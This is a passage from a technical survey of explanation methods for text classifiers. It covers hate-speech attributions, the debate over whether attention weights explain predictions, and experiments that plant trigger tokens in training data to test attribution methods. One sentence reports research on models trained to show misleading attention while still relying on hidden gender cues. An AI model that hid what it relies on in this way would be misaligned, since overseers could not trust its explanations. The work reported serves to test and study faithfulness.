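Deleting the names also reduces false alarms, but the model then misses more real hate speech. The *Reproducibility Report* (2021) on this study also describes this problem. The stronger penalty reduces false alarms by the same amount with little or no loss of F1. These figures are averages over ten training runs. The differences in F1 between the ordinary and penalised models are small compared with the variation between runs, while the fall in false alarms from 22 to 10 per cent is much larger than that variation. When the researchers trained BERT on sentences from Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum, instead of Gab posts, the penalty reduced false alarms on New York Times articles from 7.7 to 4.6 per cent.

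This is much better evidence than a match with human highlights. The attributions predicted an error on new text, the error occurred, and reducing the attributed importance made it less common. Attribution was only partly responsible for this result, because the logistic regression had already supplied the names. Sampling and occlusion confirmed that BERT shared the problem and provided a quantity to penalise. Not all of the changes in word importance after retraining were sensible. "Muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking of important words while "poisoned" and "blamed" rose, but "stayed" and "ought" also entered the top twenty.

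### Scores from recent studies

Later researchers have often trained classifiers on the human highlights. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) trains attention weights to match the highlights, a method called Supervised Rational Attention (SRA). *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (Qureshi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trains several versions of RoBERTa, each with a different attribution method pushed towards the highlights. *X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026) collects new highlights for English, Hindi and Telugu posts. It trains first on those highlights and then on words chosen by its own attribution method.

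The table gives token F1 against human highlights. It also gives comprehensiveness, the drop in the model's confidence when the highlighted words are missing. BERTimbau is a Portuguese version of BERT, and MuRIL is a similar model for Indian languages.

| Model and data | Explanation | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, HateXplain | Attention, ordinary training | 0.50 | 0.45 |
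| BERT, HateXplain | Attention, SRA | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| RoBERTa, HateXplain | Attention, trained on highlights | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| RoBERTa, HateXplain | Integrated gradients, trained on highlights | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| BERTimbau, Instagram comments | SHAP, ordinary training | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| BERTimbau, Instagram comments | Attention, SRA | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| MuRIL, English tweets | X-MuTeST | 0.51 | 0.84 |

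For BERT, RoBERTa and BERTimbau, the explanation that agrees better with people has lower comprehensiveness. The difference for BERT is small, and the two BERTimbau scores come from different samples of comments, so I would not read much into the exact size of the differences. Rows from different studies are even harder to compare. On HateXplain, Eilertsen and colleagues count a word as correct if at least half of the annotators marked it, while Qureshi and colleagues require only one.

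Carvalho, Gonçalo Oliveira and Silva (2026) found a similar split in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Explanations for Hate Speech Classification in Portuguese*. Removing the words that SHAP or LIME picked out hurt their classifiers more than removing words that people or language models had chosen. The words that justify a label to a person apparently differ somewhat from the words a classifier depends on most.

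X-MuTeST's token F1 needs particular care because its final explanation adds words chosen by a separate language model, Llama 3.1. Those words may match an annotator's choices without having influenced the classifier. On the Hindi posts, Llama's own highlights had a token F1 of 0.43, about the same as the full system's. Yet Llama classified only 52 per cent of the posts correctly, although always answering "not hate" would be correct for about two-thirds of the dataset. A model can evidently find the words people would mark and still be poor at deciding whether a post is hateful.

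### Did training change the reasoning or the display?

BERT's attention comes from 144 "heads", twelve in each of twelve layers, and each head has its own set of weights. SRA takes one head in one of the later layers and adds a second term to the training loss. In simplified form, for a post of *L* tokens,

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{class}} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} (a_i - r_i)^2$$

where $a_i$ is the share of the head's attention that token *i* receives and $r_i$ is 1 if the annotators marked the token and 0 if they did not. The second term applies only to hateful and offensive posts.

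Eilertsen and colleagues illustrate the effect with the sentence "Go back to where you came from — but I don't hate all immigrants". Ordinary BERT gives the most attention to "you" (0.286), then "go" (0.160) and "back" (0.120). After SRA, the top words are "all" (0.445) and "hate" (0.394), which the annotators had marked. The researchers treat this as a move from surface features to meaningful ones. But the hostile part of the sentence is the order to go back, which contains all three of ordinary BERT's top words, while "hate" appears in a denial. A keyword list would also have picked "hate". One would have to delete words and run each model again to learn which ones mattered to it.

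The rest of the evidence suggests that SRA mostly changed which words the attention highlights. As α rises from 0 to 100, the head's token F1 climbs from 0.12 to 0.68, but the classifier's own F1 stays between 0.67 and 0.69 with no clear trend. The choice of head also makes little difference, since all twelve in the layer end up with a token F1 of about 0.65 when trained. If a head can learn to match the annotators with little change in the classifier's performance, the later layers may be making little use of what that head now highlights.

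The erasure scores support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Comprehensiveness is 0.417 with SRA and 0.447 for the attention of an ordinary BERT, so removing SRA's better-looking highlights hurts the prediction no more than removing BERT's. Sufficiency improves from 0.057 to −0.013, so the model with SRA is slightly more confident when it sees only the highlighted words than when it sees the full text. On a dataset full of slurs, this is weak evidence of new reasoning, because an ordinary BERT might be just as confident if it saw the same words. The published scores don't show whether it would be, because they test each model only on its own highlights.

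A better check is to train the attention and then explain the model by another method. Eilertsen and colleagues report this check for an older recurrent network that Mathew and colleagues had trained on the highlights. The token F1 of its attention rose from 0.369 to 0.506, but that of LIME, which uses only inputs and outputs, rose from 0.386 to 0.407. Most of the gain was therefore specific to the attention weights. Rehman and colleagues found a larger gain under LIME with MuRIL on English tweets, where token F1 rose from 0.391 to 0.455 and comprehensiveness from 0.737 to 0.799.

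In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) trained RoBERTa to predict the highlights through a separate output, then explained its classifications with integrated gradients and SHAP. The explanations' agreement with people, measured by AUPRC, rose by 0.03 under both methods. Training on highlights can change what a classifier responds to, but usually by less than the explanation trained to match them suggests.

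Training on highlights also need not reduce the bias that Kennedy and colleagues found. One measure of that bias is roughly the chance that a model rates an abusive post that mentions no group as more abusive than a harmless post that mentions one. Training on highlights raised this from 0.709 to 0.745 for Mathew and colleagues' BERT, but with SRA it stayed at 0.72 whether α was 0 or 100. Kennedy and colleagues had penalised the effect of a group name on the model's output, so their training could succeed only by reducing that effect. SRA rewards one attention head for putting weight on the highlighted words, which the model can do without changing how those words affect its output.

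### Where one word is not enough

Indirect hate speech may contain no offensive word. One HateXplain post compares letting refugees into a country to letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop. The annotators marked "allowing", "refugees", "rabid", "foxes" and "nation". SRA moved the head's attention towards the comparison and raised the probability of hate speech from 7 to 39 per cent, but the model still classified the post as "offensive". Even an attribution that matched those five words perfectly would leave out the main point, that the writer likens refugees to foxes. The same words could appear in a news report about refugees and a rabies outbreak.

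Highlighting a reclaimed slur, one that members of a group use among themselves in a friendly or proud way, can suggest the opposite of the model's decision. Eilertsen and colleagues describe a friendly post containing such a slur. Their model correctly classified the post as not offensive, but the trained head put 99 per cent of its attention on the slur. A moderator who saw only the heat map would probably guess that the model had flagged the post. The head was trained only on hateful and offensive posts, so it may attend to slurs regardless of how they are used.

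*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language-model systems and an older moderation tool, Perspective API, on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, assuming its author also belonged to that community. Agreement between the systems and the majority of annotators ranged from slightly worse than chance to low (a Cohen's kappa of −0.10 to 0.30). WildGuard, a system designed to moderate chatbot conversations, flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one.

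The models in this test, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are well behind the current ones, so newer systems may do better. But they would have the same difficulty with highlights, because whether a slur is reclaimed can depend on who is writing, and there may be no token in the post that shows this.

Chance and Chang also added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. The models then used the wording of the definitions in their written reasons, whichever answer they gave. Some models' answers improved and others' got worse. As with SRA, the explanation was easier to change than the decision.

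Quotation causes a similar problem. Kennedy and colleagues mention a Gab post that reports that Donald Trump drew criticism for an obscene description of Haiti, El Salvador and Africa, and then adds "He was simply speaking the truth." The obscenity is a quotation, and a newspaper could print the first sentence unchanged. The second sentence makes the post hateful, though it contains no offensive word. Kennedy and colleagues say their retrained models cannot connect sentences in this way.

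### SHAP and integrated gradients on political comments

*Beyond Accuracy* (Dhara and Sheth, 2026) compared SHAP and integrated gradients on a RoBERTa classifier trained to detect toxic comments on news sites. Its accuracy was 94 per cent on 4,000 test comments, but 92 per cent of them were harmless, so a classifier that never flagged anything would have done nearly as well. RoBERTa correctly flagged 196 toxic comments, missed 120 and wrongly flagged 118 harmless ones.

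Many of the false alarms were political or emotional comments, such as a sarcastic remark that "Lady" Hillary enjoys looking down on "us poor, deplorable masses". For these comments, SHAP occasionally singled out one swear word or political term. Integrated gradients spread the credit over more words. Dhara and Sheth take this as a sign that it captures more context but is harder to read. For the toxic comments that the classifier missed, the attributions were weak and scattered.

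Dhara and Sheth list SHAP's focus on single words as a weakness of the method. But the classifier could equally be overreacting to single words, in which case SHAP's attributions would be accurate. Attribution spread across many words does not show that a model uses context either, since noise can produce the same pattern.

Dhara and Sheth's printed examples make the contrast hard to judge, because the SHAP charts show comments the model called toxic, while the integrated-gradients table shows one it called harmless. One insult can make a comment toxic, but harmlessness rarely depends on a single word, so we should expect a wider spread in that table whichever method produced it. Dhara and Sheth studied individual cases and ran no erasure tests. Removing each method's top words from the 118 false alarms would show which method had found the words responsible.

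### Replacing highlights with questions

Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) argue in *xList-Hate* that word-level explanations, including those from SHAP and LIME, show which words correlate with a decision but not the logic behind it, such as whether the writer endorses a claim or dehumanises a group. They instead ask a language model ten yes-or-no questions about a post, for example whether it targets a protected group and whether it is hostile towards that group. A small decision tree then turns the ten answers into a label, so a moderator can trace which answers led to it.

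This would suit the post about refugees and foxes, because "dehumanises a group" describes what is wrong with it better than any of its words. The method is less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on the dataset used for training, but it holds up better on other datasets. However, the tree explains only the last step. It is as hard as before to establish why the language model answered yes to a particular question, and a slur might trigger that answer too.

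### Annotators who disagree

All the plausibility scores above assume that each post has a correct highlight. Muscato and colleagues report that agreement on HateXplain, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), is only 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for highlights. The average overlap (IoU) between annotators' highlights is 0.35. Highlights from two versions of SRA, one trained on majority votes and the other on the full spread of opinion, overlap slightly more, at 0.42.

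One example is a post that calls supporters of illegal immigration and "islamic culture refugees" idiots. Two annotators labelled it hateful and one labelled it offensive. All three marked "immigration", "islamic", "progressives" and "globalists", but only the one who chose "offensive" marked "idiot". A majority vote therefore drops the post's only plain insult. If a classifier labelled the post offensive because of "idiot", a faithful highlight of that word would score zero against the majority, even though it would match one annotator's label and part of that annotator's reason for it.

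Some of the labels may also be wrong. Two researchers reviewed the 597 test posts on which SRA disagreed with the HateXplain label and considered 335 of the labels questionable. Without those posts, the model's F1 rose from 0.68 to 0.80. Some increase was inevitable, because the researchers removed only posts that had counted as the model's mistakes.

Better instructions can make annotators more consistent. Rehman and colleagues found only moderate to substantial agreement in their first rounds, so they gave the annotators more guidance and had them mark the posts again. Overall kappa then reached 0.81 to 0.85, depending on the language. This makes the highlights more consistent as training data, but some of the agreement comes from the guidance, and different guidelines might have led annotators to agree just as closely on different words.

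## Attention weights on tasks that do not need attention

In the hate-speech experiments, training could shift an attention head's weight onto the words people had marked while hardly changing the classifier's F1. The dispute over attention as an explanation began in 2019, and much of it is about which tasks to test on, because on several of the datasets a model does almost as well without learned attention.

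Most of the models in the dispute were recurrent networks, the standard design for text before transformers. These networks read a text one token at a time, in both directions, and produce a vector $h_i$ for each token that also reflects the tokens around it. A single attention layer then gives each token a weight $\alpha_i$. The weights add up to 1, and the final classifier sees only the weighted sum

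$$h_\alpha = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$$

Since a token with a weight near zero adds almost nothing to this sum, it is tempting to read the weights as an explanation.

### Jain and Wallace's two tests

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention explains predictions, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the attention weights should change the predictions. They compared token rankings from attention with those from gradients and leave-one-out, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. To see whether predictions changed, they shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the classifier's output by no more than 0.01.

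Attention did poorly on both tests. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between attention weights and gradients was between 0.35 and 0.47 on film reviews, news articles and hospital records, and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts about sport. In one negative film review, most of the attention fell on "waste" in the phrase "what a waste of time". Jain and Wallace found other weights that emphasized "was" and gave the same output, a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006.

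They suspected that the recurrent network was responsible, because each $h_i$ can contain information from the whole text. As an invented example, suppose the review is "what a waste", each token's vector is a single sentiment value, and the classifier uses the logistic function to turn the weighted sum into a probability of Positive.

| Sentiment values of the three tokens | 0.8 of the weight on "waste" | 0.8 of the weight on "what" | Equal weights |
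|---|---|---|---|
| Each token separate: 0, 0, −4 | 4% | 40% | 21% |
| Sentiment spread by the network: −3, −3, −4 | 2% | 4% | 3% |

Once the network has spread the sentiment of "waste" to the representations of neighbouring words, its prediction is much the same whichever words it attends to. Consistent with this, tau rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 on the same kinds of text when Jain and Wallace used a simpler model that processes each word separately.

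The clearest exception was a task with rare trigger words. The model read hospital discharge summaries, which averaged 1,858 tokens, and had to decide whether each patient had diabetes. When it answered yes, shuffling the attention weights changed the output a lot. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few tokens are highly reliable signs of diabetes, and the model can't make the prediction without enough attention on them. A film review usually expresses its sentiment many times, so attention can shift among several useful words.

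Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether attention identifies the vectors that matter to the final classifier, not whether those vectors still correspond to the original words. They set the highest attention weight to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the predicted class changed. In their main models, which apply attention to whole sentences at the last step, the class stayed the same for more than 85 per cent of texts on each of four datasets. They attribute this partly to redundancy, since a question about sport, for example, may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic.

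When vectors were removed one after another until the prediction changed, ranking them by gradient usually required fewer removals than ranking them by attention. In every model that mixed information between neighbouring tokens or sentences, ranking by gradient required fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as ranking by attention did. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

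### Freezing attention to equal weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, questioned whether these datasets could test attention. They retrained Jain and Wallace's recurrent model with every token's weight fixed at the same value, so the classifier received a plain average. If learned attention helps, this should lower performance. The scores below are F1 for the positive class, using their reproduction of the original model.

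| Dataset | Task | Learned attention | Equal weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Diabetes or not | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Anemia | Acute or chronic anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| IMDB | Sentiment of full film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| SST | Sentiment of film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Baseball or hockey | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| AG News | World or business news | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

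Attention offers little or no benefit on the last three datasets. The 20 Newsgroups test set has only 334 posts, so its performance drop without attention amounts to a few posts. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped AG News and 20 Newsgroups as test cases because, they wrote, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They called SST borderline and kept it, although its drop is nearly the same as that of 20 Newsgroups. In SST's favour, they found that models trained on it from different random starting points learned similar attention patterns.

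They also objected to how Jain and Wallace had found their alternative weights. The search treated each text separately and left the rest of the model alone, so no trained model had actually produced those weights. With about 179 tokens in an average IMDB review and a single output to match, it is not surprising that many combinations work. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a whole second model to copy the first model's predictions while attending to different tokens:

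$$\mathcal{L} = \text{difference in predictions} - \lambda \cdot \text{difference in attention}$$

Such models exist for all four remaining datasets, with F1 scores within 0.01 of the original. Still, moving attention very far generally made the predictions diverge, more than Jain and Wallace's results would suggest. SST was again the exception, as attention could move almost any distance without making the predictions diverge further. One would expect this if the task does not need attention.

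Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave the recurrent model's attention weights to a simpler classifier that sees each word separately. On Diabetes, this classifier had an F1 of 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the recurrent model's weights. Weights from the second, deliberately different model gave only 0.503. The recurrent model's weights therefore pick out words that help predict the label, so they are not arbitrary. This does not show that the recurrent model relied on those words, because a keyword list might help the simpler classifier too.

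### Attention as a gate

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, offered a reason why attention would matter more on some tasks than others. When the input is a single text, the weight of token *i* before rescaling depends only on that token's own vector and on parameters fixed after training:

$$\alpha_i \propto \exp\bigl(c^\top \tanh(W h_i + b)\bigr)$$

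They compare this to a gate, a component that lets some signals through more strongly than others. In "This is a great movie. Too bad it is not available on home video", the highest weights go to "great", "too" and "bad". The layer has apparently learned to let both positive and negative sentiment words through. When the input is a pair of texts, the formula also includes a vector for the other text, so the same word can get a high weight for one question and a low weight for another. In translation, the weights change with each word the model writes.

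Their experiments compare learned attention with equal weights, imposed either from the start of training or after it. Scores are percent accuracy, except for translation, which is scored with BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

| Task | Learned attention | Change if trained with equal weights | Change if weights made equal after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, sentiment | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
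| IMDB, sentiment | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 |
| AG News, topic | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Yelp, review rating | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 |
| SNLI, inference between two sentences | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 |
| MultiNLI, inference between two sentences | 61.1 | −26.6 | −28.7 |
| CNN, questions about news articles | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 |
| Multi30k, translation | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 |
| News Commentary, translation | 12.6 | −8.7 | −11.8 |

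The paired-text results exaggerate this contrast. In these models, the second text influences the classifier only through the attention weights, so fixing the weights hides that text completely. Accuracy on SNLI then falls to 33.9 per cent, about the same as guessing among three labels. The drop would occur whether or not the model's attention highlighted the right words. Translation is a fairer comparison, because the source sentence still reaches the model as an average. Even so, the BLEU score falls by a third on Multi30k and by more than two-thirds on News Commentary.

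Vashishth and colleagues also asked annotators whether the three most heavily weighted words were relevant to the prediction. On IMDB film reviews, annotators judged the words relevant in 84 per cent of cases with the original weights and 12 per cent after shuffling, but accuracy fell only from 91 to 84 per cent. On bAbI, a set of artificial question-answering tasks, shuffling reduced accuracy from 98 to 24 per cent. Attention on film reviews can look convincing to people even though the model's predictions depend little on it.

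The gate argument does not fully explain these results. If a gate blocked every word except "waste", its weights would explain the prediction well, because the classifier would have nothing else to use. The diabetes task also has a single text and the same attention formula, yet equal weights lowered F1 more there than on any other dataset Wiegreffe and Pinter tried. The spread of evidence through the text seems to matter at least as much as whether the task has one text or two.

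### Does the failure count against attention or against the task?

The answer differs between Jain and Wallace's two tests. If every token's vector contains the sentiment of the whole review, almost any weights will give the same prediction. The shuffling test then mostly measures redundancy in the data and the network, so a failure on film reviews is weak evidence about attention on other tasks.

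Poor agreement between attention weights and gradients is harder to explain by the choice of task. Jain and Wallace also tested question answering and inference between sentences, which do need attention, and the average Kendall's tau was only 0.17 to 0.42, no better than on film reviews. Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the study convincing. But it isn't decisive either, because gradients may also be unfaithful, as Jain and Wallace acknowledge.

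A model may rely on attention even when the task does not need it. On IMDB, a model trained with equal weights loses only 0.8 points, so the task hardly needs attention. But making the weights equal in a model that was trained with learned attention lowers its score by 6.3 points, so that model depends somewhat on its weights. An explanation is supposed to describe the model at hand, so the retraining test alone is not enough reason to discard a dataset.

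Even if film reviews are a poor test of attention in general, the failure still counts against a developer's plan to display attention on them. A heat map centred on "waste" suggests that the model would have answered differently if it had attended to other words, but often it would have given the same answer. A model can even be trained to produce misleading attention weights. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models that put little attention on gender words but still used them in their predictions.

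In a talk on their paper, Wiegreffe and Pinter recommended studying tasks where attention is necessary. More generally, a task must require whatever it is used to test. Much of the field still used text classification, the most common task in the table of later studies in *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022). Choosing a task that needs attention is also not enough, because the large loss on SNLI doesn't show which words the attention should have highlighted. A later experiment with articles in beer reviews deals with that problem by planting the deciding words in the data.

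Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) accounted for redundancy in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* by masking the top-scored tenth of the tokens, retraining the model, recalculating the scores and repeating the process. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", masking "great" leaves enough evidence for a retrained model to get the answer right. A faithful method should then rank "liked" highly, so that the next round masks it too. With such a method, performance should fall faster than it does with random masking.

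They applied this to Jain and Wallace's recurrent model and to RoBERTa on eight datasets, but scored attention only for the recurrent model. No method was consistently the most faithful, and the results depended on both the model and the task. Every round trains a new model, so the test is better evidence of whether a method can find informative words than of how the original model made a particular prediction.

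### Attention in larger models

The 2019 results come from recurrent networks and a few early transformers and do not carry over directly to current language models. In a transformer, each token's weights depend on which token is gathering information, so the gate argument fails even for a single text. Vashishth and colleagues found that shuffling BERT's attention across its layers substantially reduced accuracy on single texts as well as text pairs. This shows that BERT's accuracy depends on its attention, but not that a heat map of the weights identifies the important words.

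In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased the attention that four small language models of 0.1 to 3 billion parameters paid to articles, prepositions and punctuation. Average attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24 per cent at short range. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or the smallest LLaMA model, and seemed to get worse in a larger LLaMA model. In OPT, the effects were mixed and roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens contribute through the information in their vectors, not through how much attention they receive. However, the increase in attention was small in absolute terms, for example from 0.0112 to 0.0139, and they did not check that attention had risen at the longer distances where they looked for an effect.

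Basu and Chakraborty's comparisons of attention with random words partly fit the 2019 pattern. When they kept only the most attended words, attention's win rate was between 64 and 86 per cent for all seven language models on e-SNLI, which has paired sentences. On SST-2, which has single texts, it was between 45 and 68 per cent. But on IMDB, which also has single texts, it ranged from 44 to 95 per cent, so the number of texts in each input does not predict how well attention will do.

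Much of the difficulty may come from averaging heads that do different jobs. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learn a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for each head *h* in each layer *ℓ* and score a part of the input by

$$s_i = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h,i}$$

where $a_{\ell h,i}$ is the attention the head gives to part *i* while the model writes its answer. To learn the coefficients, they remove random parts of 2,000 training inputs, 32 times each, and fit the scores to the resulting changes in the answer's probability. On summarisation and question answering, a plain average over heads did poorly for Phi-3.5-mini, while the learned combination did about as well as methods that need many removals for every new input. It was trained to predict the effect of removing text and then judged by the same standard, so it inherits the weaknesses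 of erasure tests, including their trouble with redundant evidence.

One example is a question about an American football player's shortest field goal. Phi-3.5-mini answers that it was 21 yards and adds that he made three field goals, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. The plain average gives its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token in the article, while the learned combination gives high scores to words related to the three distances. These scores show where the model found the numbers, but not how it worked out which was smallest.

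## Trigger tokens planted in training data

In all the cases so far, researchers had to judge attributions without knowing which words the model had relied on. Bastings and colleagues avoided this problem by writing the deciding words into the training data themselves. This creates a known-answer task, where researchers know in advance which tokens the model must rely on.

They aim to help developers debug models. They define a shortcut as a rule that a model has learned from its training data and that would fail if the data changed slightly. For example, sentiment classifiers trained on IMDB learn to largely ignore the text of a review that contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". A developer would want a heat map to show that. Earlier studies had checked attributions against human judgement, gradients, changes in predicted probability or simpler stand-in models, and had recommended different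 methods.

### The protocol

Bastings and colleagues first choose a type of shortcut and invent tokens for it that appear nowhere in the original data, so no existing text can contradict the shortcut. In an example from their blog, they add two nonsense words, "zeroa" and "onea", to BERT's vocabulary.

Next, the researchers create synthetic examples by drawing a text at random from the dataset, inserting the invented tokens at random positions and assigning the label that the rule prescribes, regardless of the text's meaning. For example, "A charming and zeroa fun onea movie" is labelled negative. Adding these examples makes the dataset 20 per cent larger. The researchers do not tune this figure. They want enough synthetic examples for the model to learn the rule, but not so many that it gets worse at the real task.

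They then train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data alone. After checking that the first model has learned the rule, they run each attribution method on test texts that all contain the shortcut and see whether the planted tokens rank highest.

They tried three shortcuts, shown here with the token names from the blog.

| Shortcut | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
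| Single token | "zeroa" means negative and "onea" means positive | "a charming zeroa movie" is negative |
| Token in context | The same, but only if a third invented token, "contoken", is also present | "a charming zeroa movie" stays positive; "a contoken charming zeroa movie" is negative |
| Ordered pair | If both "zeroa" and "onea" appear, the first one decides | "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" is negative; swapping the two tokens makes it positive |

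The two-token rules imitate ratings. A "3" alone does not make a review negative, and neither do a "3" and a "10" in unrelated sentences. The researchers also planted single tokens in some ordinary training texts, without changing the labels, to stop the model from reacting to only one token of a pair.

The experiments used SST-2, IMDB and a set of Wikipedia comments, 9 per cent of which are toxic. The models were BERT and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network.

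### Why the two checks are needed

Every model trained on mixed data got at least 99.7 per cent of the synthetic test texts right. The models trained only on the original data got 50 per cent, which is chance.

The first model's high score shows only that something in the texts predicts the label. The second model classifies normal reviews well but scores at chance on these texts, which shows that ordinary words do not predict the label. The two models have the same design and differ only in their training data, so the planted tokens must explain the gap. Ordinary words can't have had much influence on the first model's answers either. On the sentiment datasets, the planted label contradicts the review in about half of the texts, so the model would have made many mistakes if words like "charming" had outweighed planted tokens like "zeroa".

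The shortcut models also remained good at the original task, losing no more than 0.6 percentage points on average. This matters because Bastings and colleagues wanted models that, like real ones, mix simple rules with complicated ones. Wholly artificial data makes it easier to guarantee what a model uses, but the findings may not carry over to real models.

For the two-token shortcuts, the two checks don't quite show that a model uses both tokens. Every synthetic test text contains the complete shortcut, so a model that used "zeroa" and ignored "contoken" would also score 100 per cent. Training discourages this, since such a model would get many of the texts with a lone token wrong, but the checks don't include such texts. If a model did ignore "contoken", a faithful attribution method would correctly rank that token low and get a lower score as a result.

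### Results

The main measure is precision at *k*, where *k* is the number of tokens in the shortcut (one or two). For a set *D* of test texts,

$$p@k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{|\text{top}_k(x) \cap G(x)|}{k}$$

where $\text{top}_k(x)$ is the set of the *k* highest-scored tokens and $G(x)$ the set of planted ones. If a method's top two tokens are "zeroa" and "charming", it scores 0.5 on that text. A second measure, mean rank, is how far down the ranking one has to read to find all the planted tokens.

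The table gives precision on IMDB. LIME used 3,000 altered copies of each text, and integrated gradients used 100 steps.

| Model | Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LSTM | Gradient norm (L2) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
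| BERT | Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| BERT | Gradient norm (L2) | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

Seven of these eight combinations find a single planted token almost every time, but only one of the seven, the gradient norm on BERT, stays above 0.85 on both two-token shortcuts. A developer who had tested the methods only on single tokens could not have told it from the other six. On the toxicity data, LIME on BERT also falls, from 1.00 for a single token to 0.59 for a token in context and 0.78 for an ordered pair.

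All of these scores are far better than those of random rankings, which find at most 1 per cent of the planted tokens on IMDB. The methods still miss some planted tokens, and mean rank helps show how far down the list those are. With gradient times input on the LSTM, one has to read 212 tokens on average to find both tokens of the token-in-context shortcut, compared with 161 for a random ranking. One of the two tokens must often be near the bottom, where a signed method puts words that count against the label. The gradient norm scores 0.50 on the same texts with a mean rank of 22, so it usually ranks one token at or near the top and the other not far below.

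No method is best for both models. The gradient norm scores at least 0.99 with BERT on seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. With the LSTM, it scores about 0.5 on every two-token shortcut and only 0.37 on single tokens in the toxicity data. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that BERT's gradients are less noisy because BERT has residual connections, which carry each token's vector past a layer as well as through it. All the results come from one training run per model, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

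### Why two tokens are harder

A single planted token nearly meets the linearity assumption that tokens contribute independently. When two tokens are planted as a pair, each token's effect depends on the other and can also depend on the rest of the review.

Suppose a model has learned the ordered-pair rule perfectly and otherwise goes by the review's sentiment. Given "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie", it answers Negative. Deleting either planted token breaks the pair and returns the answer to Positive, so leave-one-out gives both tokens full credit. If the two tokens swap places, the model answers Positive. Deleting either one then leaves the answer unchanged, because the model falls back on the review's positive sentiment. Leave-one-out therefore gives both tokens zero, even though the model followed the same rule both times.

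Bastings and colleagues repeated the experiment with shortcuts that always contradicted the original label, and the results were very similar. The low scores therefore seem to come more from the pairs themselves than from texts in which the planted label happens to match the review. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) reports related failures on artificial data built from AND and OR rules. None of the attribution methods it analysed captured all the information needed for the classification in every scenario.

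### From a gradient to a score

Small technical choices changed the results as much as the choice of method did. BERT's gradient for one token has 768 entries, and there are several ways to reduce them to a single score. Here are two invented tokens whose gradients have three entries each.

| Gradient | Mean | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| (3, −3, 0.1) | 0.03 | 4.24 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.20 | 0.35 |

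The model's output is far more sensitive to the first token, but that token's large gradient entries cancel out in the mean. The mean measures how the output would change if every entry of the embedding rose by the same small amount, and there is no reason to care about that particular change. With BERT on single tokens in SST-2, the gradient norm has a precision of 0.99 and the mean has 0.41. Some researchers preferred the mean because, unlike a norm, it keeps a sign.

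The main choice in integrated gradients is the baseline, which Sarpong and Commey describe as answering the question "compared to what?" The results below are for BERT. The padding token is filler that brings short texts up to a common length.

| Baseline | SST-2, single token | SST-2, ordered pair | IMDB, single token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Padding token | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
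| Mask token | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.99 |

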